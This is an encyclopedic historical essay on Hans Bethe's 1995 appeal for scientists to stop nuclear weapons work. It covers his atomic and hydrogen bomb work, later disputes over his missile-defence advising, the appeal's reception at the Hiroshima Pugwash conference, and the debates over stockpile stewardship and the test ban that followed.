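# Hans Bethe's 1995 call for scientists to stop work on nuclear weapons

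## Bethe's work on nuclear weapons before 1995

Hans Bethe (1906–2005) was a German-born American physicist who led the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs. In July 1995, shortly before the fiftieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, he called on scientists in all countries to stop working on nuclear weapons. He had at times refused such work himself, but after hesitating he helped to build the atomic bomb. He publicly opposed the hydrogen bomb, joined the project soon afterwards, and later called the weapon a calamity.

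The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) circulated the 1995 letter. Veterans of the wartime bomb programme had founded the group in 1945 to try to prevent a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, according to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), an account of the physicist Frank von Hippel's career. Pugwash, also part of this history, is a series of international conferences on arms control and disarmament that scientists have held since 1957. It is named after the village in Nova Scotia that hosted the first one.

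### The atomic bomb

Bethe, a refugee from Nazi Germany, was already a leading theorist when the war began. His 1939 research on how the sun turns hydrogen into helium later won him a Nobel Prize (Garwin and von Hippel's obituary, *In Memoriam*). After the fall of France in 1940 he sought out military work on his own initiative, and worked on armour penetration, shock waves and then radar. The fullest short account of these years is *Hans in War and Peace* (2005) by Garwin and Gottfried, who write as his friends and political allies.

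For months Bethe turned down requests to join the atomic bomb project. He thought it a boondoggle because he did not believe anyone could produce enough weapons-grade uranium before the war ended. A visit to Chicago changed his mind. Enrico Fermi was close to a self-sustaining chain reaction there, which meant that plutonium might be used as well as uranium. Bethe's early reluctance was therefore about feasibility, whereas his 1995 letter asked scientists to refuse weapons work because of the harm it may cause.

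In a fission bomb, a neutron enters a nucleus of uranium or plutonium and splits it, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. The reaction keeps growing once enough material is in one place. The Hiroshima bomb did this by firing one piece of uranium at another down a gun barrel. Plutonium gives off too many stray neutrons for that method, so Los Alamos had to crush a ball of it with a surrounding shell of explosives. The laboratory could not yet measure many of the quantities this design depended on, so Bethe's division calculated them, mostly with desk calculators. Bethe himself worked on some of the hardest problems, including the initiator that supplies the first neutrons.

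Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British team. He had joined the work because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He left when it became clear late that year that there would be no German bomb, and he later helped to found Pugwash. Bethe had also begun war work with Germany in mind, but he stayed until the war was over. The laboratory tested its first bomb in July 1945 without Rotblat, which shows how little one scientist's refusal may change.

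### Refusing the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei. These nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse in quantity only at extremely high temperatures, and a fission bomb has to supply the heat. Bethe was alarmed by how much more powerful a hydrogen bomb could be than a fission bomb. In *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he described its power as essentially unlimited, since it grows with the amount of heavy hydrogen inside. He considered a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The radius of severe blast damage would increase from one mile to ten, since it grows as the cube root of the power. Lethal flash burns would reach twenty miles or more, since their range grows as the square root.

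Pressure to build the hydrogen bomb rose after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Edward Teller, a friend of Bethe's who had been preoccupied with fusion weapons since the war, wanted a crash programme. That October he and Bethe visited J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, in Princeton. Bethe decided around then not to take part. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe’s Interview (1982)*, he insisted to the historian Martin Sherwin that he had decided independently of anything Oppenheimer said. On 29 October he appeared before the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. They mainly wanted to know whether the bomb was feasible. Bethe recalled that he probably told them this was uncertain, and he volunteered that nobody should build it. His reasons were much the same as those of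 James Conant, a committee member, who thought atomic bombs were bad enough and did not want any responsibility for making them more powerful.

President Truman announced at the end of January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. An order then stopped government officials and staff from discussing the bomb in public. Bethe, who was not a government employee, argued against it in print.

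The usual argument for the hydrogen bomb was that it is better to lose one's life than one's liberty. Bethe agreed with the principle but denied that it applied here. He wrote that a war fought with hydrogen bombs would destroy liberty along with the people, because physical ruin brings moral ruin, and he pointed to what hunger and homelessness had done to Germany. He added that the United States objected mainly to the Soviet Union's methods, and would lose its case against them if it responded with mass slaughter.

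He also doubted that the weapon would make the United States stronger. Once both sides had it, he thought, the United States would be more exposed because it had more large cities, many of them near the sea. Ordinary atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. He saw only one valid reason to build hydrogen bombs, which was to deter the Soviet Union from using its own. In that case, he said, the government should promise never to use them first. Bethe and eleven other physicists had proposed such a promise on 4 February. Their proposal was a request to the government, not a promise by scientists to stay out of the work.

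### Joining the project

Soon afterwards Bethe went to work on the hydrogen bomb himself. According to Garwin and Gottfried, he hoped to show that it could not be built in practice. Richard Garwin, a young physicist who dealt with him at Los Alamos in the summer of 1951, recalled in *The Secret Hans* (Garwin 2006) that Bethe's task was to learn whether the bomb could be made.

The hope was reasonable at first. Teller's favoured design, the "classical super", was a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which a nearby fission explosion was supposed to ignite. Later in 1950 Stanislaw Ulam and Fermi showed that the reaction would not start and spread efficiently. But in the spring of 1951 Teller and Ulam found a better design, radiation implosion, in which radiation from the fission bomb drives the compression of the fusion fuel. Bethe presented the idea to a meeting in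 Princeton that June, because Teller thought that Oppenheimer and the physicist I. I. Rabi would take it better from him. Bethe led the theoretical group for the megaton weapon and spent more than a year at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1953.

Bethe switched mainly because he thought the Soviet Union would find the design too. He told Sherwin that the idea was "almost sure to succeed" once somebody had conceived it. His argument depends on several assumptions, some weaker than others.

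Bethe forecast that Soviet physicists would have the idea in good time. Sherwin objected that able people do not always see what looks obvious afterwards, since German scientists had started on the atomic bomb about two years before the Americans and had got nowhere. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of this general type in November 1955, three years after the United States, which gives Bethe's forecast some support.

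Another assumption is that Soviet leaders would have gone ahead whatever Washington did. Bethe had warned against it in 1950, when he wrote that the American decision might have prompted a Soviet one and showed that the bomb was thought feasible. Later evidence supports Bethe's 1951 position. Garwin and Gottfried, citing the memoirs of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, report that the Soviet authorities would never have considered an agreement to hold back.

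He also had to assume that it would be intolerable for the United States to face a Soviet hydrogen bomb without having one of its own. A year earlier he had argued that the existing atomic arsenal could "even the score", though he granted that some people might want to retaliate in kind. Even if the United States needed the weapon, whether it needed Bethe depends on his replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the work if he had refused. Ulam and Teller had the crucial idea without him. But Teller chose him to present it because of who he was, so at least part of what he gave the project would have been hard to get elsewhere.

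His other reason was that the government had already made the decision. As a principle, this means a scientist may argue against a weapon until the government decides, and then should, or at least may, help. This cannot fully explain Bethe's case, because he was still attacking Truman's January 1950 decision that April.

In 1954 Bethe wrote a history of the H-bomb project, which was kept secret at the time. He ended it by writing, "I still believe that the development of the H-bomb is a calamity." He thought the government should have paused before deciding to build the bomb and tried to reach an agreement with the Soviet Union. Once it had decided, he "cooperated to the best of [his] ability", and he did not say that he had been wrong to do so. Looking back later on his weapons work, he said that each step had seemed logical, but that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist".

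### Adviser and critic

Bethe next tried to limit the weapons from inside the government. In 1957 he became one of the first members of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), where he pressed for a study of whether a nuclear test ban was technically workable. As Panofsky (2005) describes in *An Episode among the Many Contributions of Hans Bethe*, President Eisenhower had taken up the idea that scientists from the opposing states should agree on how to monitor a ban before negotiations began. Bethe chaired the American study and advised the American delegation at the first conference held for this purpose, in Geneva in 1958.

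The test ban was originally meant to cover all tests above a few kilotons. Teller and his associates then found that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could reduce its seismic signal by a factor of up to seventy. Bethe was sceptical, but he did the calculation himself and concluded that they were right in principle, though this damaged the case for the ban he wanted. In 1960 he complained in the *Atlantic Monthly* that insisting on complete security could leave a country less secure. The 1963 treaty left underground testing legal and did little to slow the arms race.

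Bethe openly opposed the government over missile defence. Its own advisers had long recognised that an attacker could cheaply swamp a defence of cities with decoys and disguised warheads, and that deploying one would provoke the other side to build more missiles. But in 1967 the Johnson administration decided to deploy Sentinel, an antiballistic missile (ABM) system whose interceptors carried nuclear warheads. Bethe and Garwin published a critique in *Scientific American* in March 1968, after a security review, and both testified to Congress. The article became the basic document of the campaign against Sentinel. In the 1980s Bethe did similar work against President Reagan's plan for defences in space. An early report he worked on greatly overestimated how many satellites the system would need. His co-author Kurt Gottfried found the error, and the group disclosed it at once. The corrected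 figures still supported their conclusion that the attacker could overwhelm the system at much lower cost.

### The dispute with Benjamin Wilson

The Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson challenged this picture on 5 January 2026 in a *Bulletin* article titled "How Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin served the missile defense system they publicly criticized". According to the newsletter of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), he charged that the two physicists became public "opponents" of the Pentagon's systems while continuing to work privately on behalf of the administration's policy. The article is part of a larger argument Wilson makes in his book *Strange Stability*. In the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he said that scientists with a reputation for restraining the arms race in fact represented weapons contractors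 and other security institutions, and always argued for more research on better weapons.

The 1968 article is central to the case. According to Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, an essay that shares the book's title, Wilson shows that Bethe and Garwin, who both held contracts with weapons makers at the time, submitted a draft in favour of the system and that the magazine's editors steered them into opposing it. Garwin and Gottfried gave a different account in 2005, in which Garwin was describing his own conduct. They said that Bethe had decided to oppose deployment publicly before the government announced it, and that the magazine's publisher urged Bethe and Garwin to write.

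Four replies to Wilson followed in the *Bulletin*. Frank von Hippel, who had worked with both physicists, answered what he called an attack on their integrity; the Bulletin's newsletter (2026) announced his piece on 23 February. Peace Magazine's obituary, *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, describes Garwin as an adviser who told the government about the costs and benefits of a technology as well as how to develop it, which brought him into conflict with the Nixon administration. Herbert Lin's "Facts and physics still matter" came next and responded to Wilson's historiography. Garwin's son Tom gave his reply the angriest title, "Senseless obloquy", and contended that Wilson had misportrayed both men, according to the newsletter of 30 March (2026).

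In the fourth reply, *Responsibility in scholarship*, published on 3 April, the historian Barton Bernstein (2026) went through Wilson's evidence document by document and found several places where he thought Wilson had overstated what the documents showed. PSAC wrote in 1960 that there "may be" valid arguments concerning an earlier interceptor, Nike-Zeus, but Wilson dropped the "may be". Wilson wrote that Bethe recommended $335 million for missile defence that year, but Bernstein thought the letter was ambiguous and might have endorsed a $63 million cut. Wilson quoted a 1965 panel report accurately but left out a warning that deployment might be to the country's long-term disadvantage.

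Bernstein's best evidence against the charge of concealment is a letter that Garwin sent to every US senator in July 1969. In it, Garwin opposed Safeguard, the system that succeeded Sentinel, and stated that he had contributed to the concepts behind it. The letter weakens the charge that he hid this work, but it also confirms that he did it. Bernstein does not deny that Bethe had a financial involvement with defence contractors, but he disputes that it shaped Bethe's positions. He also doubts that Garwin did any outside defence consulting after about 1952.

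Bernstein makes a partial concession about the 1968 article. He thinks the published text left room for a light defence, perhaps of missile sites, and that this may have troubled the magazine's editor. Wilson admitted that it was hard to say why the two physicists accepted the changes, but suggested that they "seem to have calculated" how to become public opponents and remain insiders. There is little evidence for that motive. Letters and drafts from the winter of 1967–68 might settle the question, but the government has closed Bethe's papers to researchers on national-security grounds. Bernstein has asked Wilson to put copies of the documents online.

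## The appeal of July 1995 and its reception

Bethe's letter is four paragraphs long and contains little argument. In 1950 he had answered the case for the hydrogen bomb point by point, but in 1995 he relied mainly on his own experience. The letter appeared on the back page of the newsletter that carried the Federation of American Scientists' *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995), the group's account of the release.

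### The argument of the letter

Bethe begins by saying that, as a division director at Los Alamos, he took part "at the most senior level" in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. At 88, he was one of the few people of that rank still alive.

He then looks back over the half-century with intense relief that nobody has used the weapons since the Second World War. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Physicist Recalls Scientists' Attitudes About the A-Bomb*, an interview for the same anniversary, he recalled that when he and his wife Rose left Los Alamos, they expected five or perhaps ten years together before the world was devastated. He is also horrified that countries built tens of thousands of weapons, a hundred times more than anyone at Los Alamos could have imagined. Garwin and Gottfried, who call the letter his "testament on the nuclear predicament", add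 that he was dismayed that the end of the Cold War had left the means of mass annihilation largely in place.

In the third paragraph, Bethe approves of the disarmament then under way but notes that some countries are still developing nuclear weapons. He does not name them, though France was an obvious candidate, since President Chirac had announced in June that it would resume testing in the Pacific. Bethe is unsure whether governments will ever agree to stop, but he writes that "individual scientists can still influence this process by withholding their skills".

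This is a modest claim, since influencing a process is much less than ending it. How much influence a refusal has depends on how easily the scientist can be replaced, which Bethe does not discuss. A large weapons laboratory can lose one physicist and carry on, as Los Alamos did after Rotblat left. A country with few trained people would find this harder, and Bethe was thinking about such countries that summer. He told The Christian Science Monitor that thousands of Russian weapons scientists were living in poverty, and that it was "a miracle" that none, as far as he knew, had defected to a country like Iran. He worried more about these scientists than about the former Soviet stockpile. His argument is most convincing for people like them, whose skills a would-be nuclear state could not easily find elsewhere.

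The appeal is less convincing as a reply to Bethe's own reasoning in 1951, when he worked on the hydrogen bomb because he expected the Soviet Union to build one too. He now called on all scientists to stop, which would remove that worry if they all complied, but he did not make any scientist's refusal conditional on the others'. An American designer who stopped work in 1995 would have had no assurance that a Russian or Chinese designer would stop too. Bethe was therefore asking weapons scientists to take a risk that he had not been willing to take himself, though the end of the Cold War had made it much smaller.

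### What the call covers

In the final paragraph, Bethe calls on "all scientists in all countries" to "cease and desist" from creating, developing, improving and manufacturing "further nuclear weapons". Creating a weapon suggests working out a new design, and developing it means making that design work. Manufacturing would include making more copies of an old design. Scientists do only part of that work, and Bethe does not mention the engineers and technicians who do the rest.

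"Improving" is the hardest of the four verbs to interpret, because of the word "further". Read strictly, the appeal allows a scientist to modify a warhead already in the arsenal, since that is not a further weapon, but then it is unclear what "improving" adds. Read more loosely, the appeal rules out any change that gives an existing warhead a new military use. It is less clear whether it also rules out a change that only makes a warhead less likely to go off by accident. The problem does not arise in the newsletter's headline, "Stop Work on Further Nuclear Weapons", which leaves out the verbs. Bethe evidently thought that maintenance was allowed, because in a 1997 letter to President Clinton he quoted the appeal and also supported stockpile stewardship, the programme that keeps existing weapons working without test explosions. The letter is reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Prominent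 Physicist Urges US Ban on New Nuclear Weapons* (1997).

Bethe extends the call, "for that matter", to other weapons of potential mass destruction, such as chemical and biological weapons. The word "further" qualifies only the nuclear ones, so he seems to have meant any such work on the others. This was an easier request because most governments had already renounced biological weapons in a 1972 treaty, and a 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons was waiting to enter into force. No treaty stopped the established nuclear powers from designing new warheads. Bethe names chemical and biological weapons only as examples and doesn't say how to decide what else counts.

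The call leaves out a good deal of weapons work. Bethe welcomes dismantlement but does not ask anyone to help with it, and he never mentions maintenance. He does not call for abolition either. "We cannot go to zero nuclear weapons", he told The Christian Science Monitor, because of "adventurous nations like Iraq and North Korea", though he thought 50 weapons would be enough, rather than 20,000.

The people who endorsed the appeal supported a call on others to stop nuclear weapons work, but did not pledge to refuse any particular work themselves. Such a pledge would have changed little for most of them, since they had left weapons work long before.

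Bethe proposed no penalty for scientists who carried on, and no help, such as legal aid or another job, for those who stopped. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) knew how much scientists could suffer for refusing. Its president, Jeremy Stone, had written *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994), a long essay on the atomic scientists' moral choices, because he expected a debate about those choices at the fiftieth anniversary. One of his cases was the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitsa, who wrote to Stalin twice in late 1945 asking to leave the bomb project. Kapitsa lost his posts and spent seven years under house arrest. Stone also reported a belief that other Soviet physicists, whose names are unknown, had refused and gone to labour camps.

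Kapitsa is an imperfect example of refusal in Bethe's sense, because he later told the American physicist Herbert York that his reasons had been neither moral nor political. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949 without him. Still, his case shows that heeding a call to scientists in all countries is far harder for some than for others, and Bethe made no allowance for this.

Stone's essay also describes an earlier idea for a worldwide refusal. Drawing on Thomas Powers's book *Heisenberg's War*, Stone wrote that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, tried in 1941 to propose to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr that physicists everywhere tell their governments that building a bomb was too big a job. Many historians doubt this account, and Bohr remembered their meeting very differently. If it is true, the plan depended on deceiving governments, whereas Bethe wanted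 scientists to refuse openly.

### Release in Hiroshima

Stone released the letter on 25 July 1995 at the annual Pugwash conference, which was meeting in Japan for the first time. According to the proceedings, *Towards a nuclear-weapon-free world* (Rotblat and Konuma 1997), 137 people from 45 countries attended the Hiroshima meeting, which ran from 23 to 29 July. The Pugwash Council, the movement's governing body, recalled that the letter arrived on the first morning, so participants may have seen it shortly before the public release. The FAS printed it in the September/October issue of its newsletter. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it in November, according to a citation by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that monitors the weapons laboratories. Later writers often loosely date the letter to the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, 6 August.

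The FAS Council endorsed the letter and then approached the group's other surviving members from the Manhattan Project era, most of whom agreed to sign. Two of them had run weapons institutions. Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium, chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1961 to 1971, when it was responsible for producing American nuclear weapons. He recalled in *A Chemist in the White House* that he had earlier spent more than three years on its General Advisory Committee, which gave the commission advice on rebuilding Los Alamos after the war. Herbert York had been the first director of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory.

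Robert Wilson, Victor Weisskopf and Philip Morrison had worked at Los Alamos during the war, and Marvin Goldberger and Jerome Karle had worked for the Manhattan Project in Chicago. Garwin, who was too young for the wartime project, also endorsed the letter.

These names made it hard to dismiss the appeal as the work of people who did not understand nuclear weapons. Their support is limited evidence of opinion among the scientists Bethe was addressing, because the seven veterans were already sponsors of the FAS and the newsletter named no endorser who was then on the staff of a weapons laboratory.

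Stone also won over all but one of the Pugwash Council members at the conference. In its final communiqué, the Council called the letter "a remarkable document" and added its endorsement. Pugwash had never issued a similar appeal, although a senior official admitted it had considered one.

The appeal was also new for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which in its fifty years had never called on scientists throughout the world to stop working on weapons. Observers remarked that scientists find it much easier to call on governments than on their colleagues, because a call on colleagues implies censure of those who disagree. One scientist called the appeal a "breath of fresh air", and many saw it as a precedent for similar efforts on other subjects. These reactions were reported by the FAS itself, which had an interest in reporting praise. The remark about censure is still a good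 one, since the disapproval of colleagues was the only pressure the appeal could exert.

The main Hiroshima newspaper reported the appeal with small pictures of Bethe, Morrison, Seaborg and York. Another paper made up a quotation in which the FAS described its effort as "part of a drive for zero nuclear weapons". The FAS thought this helpful because it gave Japanese readers a correct understanding of the group's intentions, although it misrepresented those of Bethe, who wanted a small arsenal to remain.

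The local background may explain the invention. That May, Fukushima (1995) reported in *Dawn of the Peace Movement II*, an article for a Hiroshima newspaper series, that critics complained Pugwash had drifted into technical discussion of arms control, which they said takes the existence of nuclear weapons for granted. The conference's Hiroshima Declaration, however, stated that the world could make decisive progress towards eliminating nuclear weapons and war, according to the chronology in the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Interview with Michiji Konuma on holding the Pugwash Conferences*.

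The appeal seems to have drawn little or no published criticism in 1995 and 1996. This is weak evidence that weapons scientists agreed with it, because those who disliked the letter could ignore it.

### The quarrel over the bombing

The open argument in Hiroshima was about the bombings of 1945. On the opening day Rotblat, then president of Pugwash, gave a slide lecture on the guilt of the United States in dropping the bomb. He apologised to the Japanese people as a scientist, and said of the bombs: "Their use was unjustified. Their making was unnecessary."

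Stone stood up and criticised Rotblat for not arranging for anyone to put the other side. He said that most scholars, and most of the "scientists of conscience" in the FAS, rejected this version of history. He offered to circulate a more balanced account, a pair of *Washington Post* articles by Walter Pincus. He knew that speaking out might harm the appeal, and it did persuade Japanese reporters that the FAS was hawkish. They softened after seeing press reports of the group's previous visit to Hiroshima in 1975, when Stone had proposed that no president or prime minister alone should be able to order the first use of nuclear weapons.

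Rotblat had already given his reasons in *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (Russian Peace and Democracy, 1994). He believed that Japan had been ready to surrender in May 1945 if the Allies left the Emperor alone, and that President Truman held off because he wanted to show the Russians what the new weapon could do. He therefore thought the bomb had prolonged the war by about three months. He had left Los Alamos once the danger of a German bomb had passed, which fits this view.

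Bethe believed that the atomic bombing of Japan had saved lives, most of them Japanese, because it brought a quick surrender that ended the fire-bombing of Japanese cities and made an invasion unnecessary. He speculated to The Christian Science Monitor that several more months of fire-bombing might have killed as many people as the atomic bombs did.

Rotblat and Bethe were both guessing about what would have happened without the bomb. Rotblat treated Japan's peace approaches in the spring of 1945 as a firm offer, though they were tentative and mostly unofficial. Bethe assumed that the only alternatives to the bomb were continued fire-bombing and invasion, which leaves out a negotiated surrender.

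The Federation of American Scientists called Rotblat's position a minority view but gave no count. It also quoted an unnamed participant who found the lecture "too simple, and at least partly wrong" and too close to the views of Patrick Blackett and Gar Alperovitz, who had argued that the bomb's political target was the Soviet Union. A few days later the conference heard the opposing view from a historian. The newsletter gives his name as Burton Bernstein, but he was evidently Barton Bernstein, who defended Bethe's record on missile defence in 2026.

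Scientists could support the appeal without agreeing about the bombing of 1945. In the letter, Bethe expresses relief that nobody has used nuclear weapons since the war, but he does not judge their use in 1945. He believed the bombing was right, while Rotblat, who gave the letter its largest audience within five months, believed it was wrong.

### Rotblat's Nobel lecture

Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. In his Oslo lecture on 10 December, *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, Rotblat (1995) appealed to the nuclear powers, to his fellow scientists and to ordinary citizens. He asked the scientists whether any of them should work on developing weapons of mass destruction. He said that Bethe had recently answered with a clear no, and quoted Bethe's letter in full.

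He also gave a reason for thinking refusal would work, which Bethe had not done. He cited Lord Zuckerman, for many years chief scientific adviser to the British government, who thought the arms race began in the laboratory, where technicians, not military commanders, first proposed new warheads or improvements to old ones. If Zuckerman was right, scientists who withhold their skills deprive governments of ideas for new weapons as well as labour. The history of the hydrogen bomb partly supports this view. Teller pressed for the weapon and helped find a workable design, but Truman committed the government to it before that design existed.

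Rotblat said that if all scientists followed Bethe's call, there would be no new nuclear warheads, no new chemical or biological poisons, and no French scientists at Moruroa, the Pacific atoll where France had resumed testing that September. "The arms race would be over," he said. This is nearly true by definition, since nobody would be left to design the weapons. But it does not help a scientist who expects most others to carry on, as anyone who read the letter in 1995 did. Bethe had claimed only that individuals could have some influence.

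Rotblat also made proposals that Bethe had not. He wanted whistle-blowing to become part of scientists' ethos, though he admitted that whistle-blowers could suffer greatly for it. He cited Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who had revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986 and was still in prison. He also suggested a voluntary Hippocratic oath for scientists, an idea that the US Student Pugwash Group had already taken up. An oath to refuse weapons work would be a refusal pledge, because each scientist would be promising something about their own conduct, but Rotblat did not say what the oath should contain.

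In the rest of the lecture, Rotblat argued for abolition. He wanted the nuclear powers to promise by treaty never to use the weapons first, and then to negotiate a convention banning their possession. The United States and Russia were each dismantling about 2,000 warheads a year. At that rate, he said, every warhead could be gone in little more than ten years, but existing agreements would still leave some 15,000. Bethe wanted scientists to stop making new weapons while governments kept a few dozen of the old ones, but someone who came across his letter in this lecture could easily think he shared Rotblat's programme.

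## Weapons work after the appeal

On 25 April 1997, Bethe wrote to President Clinton and asked the government to adopt the rule he had proposed to scientists two years earlier. The FAS released the letter to the press on 15 May. Disarmament Diplomacy reported that Stone called the letter a reverse replay of Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb.

### The letter to President Clinton

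Bethe wanted the United States to declare that it was not working on further weapons of mass destruction of any kind. He thought the government should not fund new nuclear weapon designs and should stop all physical experiments, however small their yield, whose primary purpose was to design a new type of weapon. He also opposed funding "computational experiments, or even creative thought" directed at new categories of weapon.

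Bethe argued his case more fully than he had in 1995. He wrote that the United States already had a very wide range of designs and needed no more. He said American laboratories were by far the most likely to invent a new kind of nuclear weapon, which other countries would eventually copy and which would then threaten Americans. He added that even reports of a failed attempt would damage the campaign for disarmament. He also asked whether Clinton wanted government scientists to invent weapons that terrorists might one day use.

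In 1951 Bethe had reasoned the other way, because he expected Soviet physicists to find the hydrogen bomb design whatever Americans did. In 1997 he believed the United States was so far ahead that nobody else would find a new design first. If that was true, the two positions are compatible.

The letter also addressed a weakness of the appeal, which was that a laboratory can replace a scientist who refuses. If the government stops paying for the work, there is no job to fill. But Bethe asked Clinton to make sure that no design work was going on "that you would not certify as absolutely required", so a president who thought a new warhead essential could have certified the work and gone ahead.

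The Disarmament Diplomacy transcription contains an error. It gives "pure-fission weapons" as Bethe's example of a new type that would probably fail, but the bombs dropped on Japan were pure-fission weapons. He must have meant pure fusion, and *The Question of Pure-Fusion Explosions under the CTBT* (Jones, Kidder and von Hippel, 1998) quotes the letter that way. A pure-fusion weapon would be a hydrogen bomb without the fission bomb that normally ignites it. It would produce no fission fallout and need no plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the materials that inspectors track to check whether a country is making bombs.

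Bethe had been unenthusiastic about such weapons for decades. As an adviser to the Eisenhower administration, he considered the case for a "completely clean" bomb and, in *Memorandum From Bethe to Killian*, told the president's science adviser that the idea did not justify further nuclear testing. His doubts in 1997 were also reasonable. In *The Question of Pure Fusion Explosions Under the CTBT*, Jones and von Hippel (1998) estimated the possible yield of a weapon based on one experimental method, in which a magnetic field powered by high explosives crushes a hot gas of heavy hydrogen. The device would weigh about three tonnes and explode with the force of 0.5 to 2.5 tonnes of high explosive, so it would be no better than an ordinary bomb at causing blast damage. But its neutrons could kill people in the open up to 200–500 metres away, a range comparable to that of a nerve gas warhead.

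### Stockpile stewardship and the test ban

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Frank von Hippel described for PBS how Congress had forced President Bush to accept limits on testing by attaching them to a bill that funded the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator in Texas, a state he needed to win for re-election. The law still allowed up to fifteen tests between late 1993 and 1996, and Clinton's staff prepared a plan to hold all of them, but Clinton extended the moratorium instead. In 1995 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded that the country could safely sign a permanent ban if it kept the usual right to withdraw in an emergency. According to Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, the study strongly influenced Clinton's decision to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty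 in 1996.

The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* explains that the negotiating history rules out even a milligram of yield. The treaty does not ban designing or manufacturing weapons, but it restrains designers indirectly because they cannot test a new design by exploding it.

Stockpile stewardship is the American substitute for testing. Technicians take warheads apart and inspect them, and physicists use computer models, based partly on data from experiments, to predict whether any changes will matter. In a subcritical experiment, high explosives compress plutonium, but the chain reaction dies out. The first, "Rebound", took place on 2 July 1997, less than seven weeks after the FAS released Bethe's letter. It drew some criticism, but most governments did not call it a violation of the treaty,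 according to the Arms Control Association's *DOE Conducts 'Subcritical' Test*. The programme also included the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, a stadium-sized laser that would set off miniature fusion explosions. Each year the secretaries of defense and energy report on the condition of the stockpile. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Annual Certification of the Nuclear Weapons*, Clinton (1998) passed on their conclusion that there was no need to resume underground tests.

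Bethe wrote that he "fully" supported stewardship because it kept the existing weapons working. There was also a political reason to support it. Jones and colleagues report that the weapons laboratories accepted the test ban in exchange for the programme, which cost $4.5 billion a year. The Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico disarmament group, complained in its critique *Stockpile Stewardship* that JASON had treated "compensation" for the loss of testing as the programme's basic principle. Bethe had wanted a test ban since the 1950s and may well have thought stewardship an acceptable trade for one.

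Bethe, the physicist Freeman Dyson and Herbert York later urged the Senate to ratify the test ban treaty. They argued that any country developing an atomic weapon would still have to test it, according to Physics World's *Physicists call on Senate to ratify treaty*. This claim is too strong for the simplest designs, since the United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design first. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Senators doubted that the country could maintain its weapons without tests or detect cheating by others, as Corden recounts. The United States still kept to its testing moratorium, which remained in force when *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* appeared in 2022.

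### Maintaining old weapons and designing new ones

Bethe's position required the laboratories to maintain old weapons without designing new ones. This is difficult to enforce because the same people and tools can do both. If a part inside a warhead corrodes, for example, a physicist has to calculate whether the warhead will still explode with its intended force. The computer program used for this calculation can also estimate the force of a warhead that nobody has built.

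The laboratories had a serious case for keeping people with design skills. Victor Reis, the official who devised the stewardship programme, told Physics Today in 1997 that nobody could be sure how the weapons would age, but that the country would expect them to work far beyond their design lifespan. The people best able to judge whether a small change mattered had learned by designing warheads and seeing them tested. They were growing older, and their successors would have no tests to learn from. JASON's report *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* listed attracting good scientists and engineers among the purposes of the new research facilities. Interesting experiments would help to recruit them and let them practise their skills.

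Los Alamos had advertised one type of fusion experiment as a way to exercise nearly all the skills needed to preserve weapons design and testing. Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons physicist, saw the danger in this. He said that fusion experiments driven directly by high explosives were "a really good way to keep your troops up to speed", but that a country true to the intent of the treaty would not do them.

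In *Dangerous Thermonuclear Quest*, Makhijani and Zerriffi (1998) objected to the United States' plan to keep "huge teams of designers" and argued that the Livermore laser was not essential to the safety or reliability of existing weapons. They wanted stewardship to exclude design altogether. They called on the nuclear powers to declare that they would neither design new weapons nor upgrade old ones, more than a year after Bethe had asked Clinton for a similar declaration. In *ITER*, Gsponer and Hurni saw a new generation of weapons scientists emerging, some to look after the arsenal and others to design its successors with simulations and laboratory tests.

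These critics worried about what the laboratories would be able to do, whereas Bethe's rule depended on an experiment's primary purpose, allowing maintenance but not work on a new weapon. Outsiders cannot easily check that purpose, and a laboratory can usually find a maintenance reason for work it wants to do. Jones and von Hippel instead proposed physical limits on fusion experiments that did not use lasers or particle beams. They proposed that, pending a review, these experiments should produce no more than about 10¹⁴ neutrons, which corresponds to a fusion energy equal to that of roughly 60 milligrams of TNT, and should use no tritium, the form of hydrogen that makes fusion easiest to ignite. Such limits are easier to verify, though they might also stop some harmless research.

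The limit Bethe called for is easier to enforce once an idea becomes a project. A physicist can think about a new warhead unnoticed, but engineering and producing one takes years and requires money from Congress. In the 2000s the laboratories designed a Reliable Replacement Warhead, which they expected to be easier to maintain without tests. Congress refused to fund it for 2008, and the programme ended soon afterwards.

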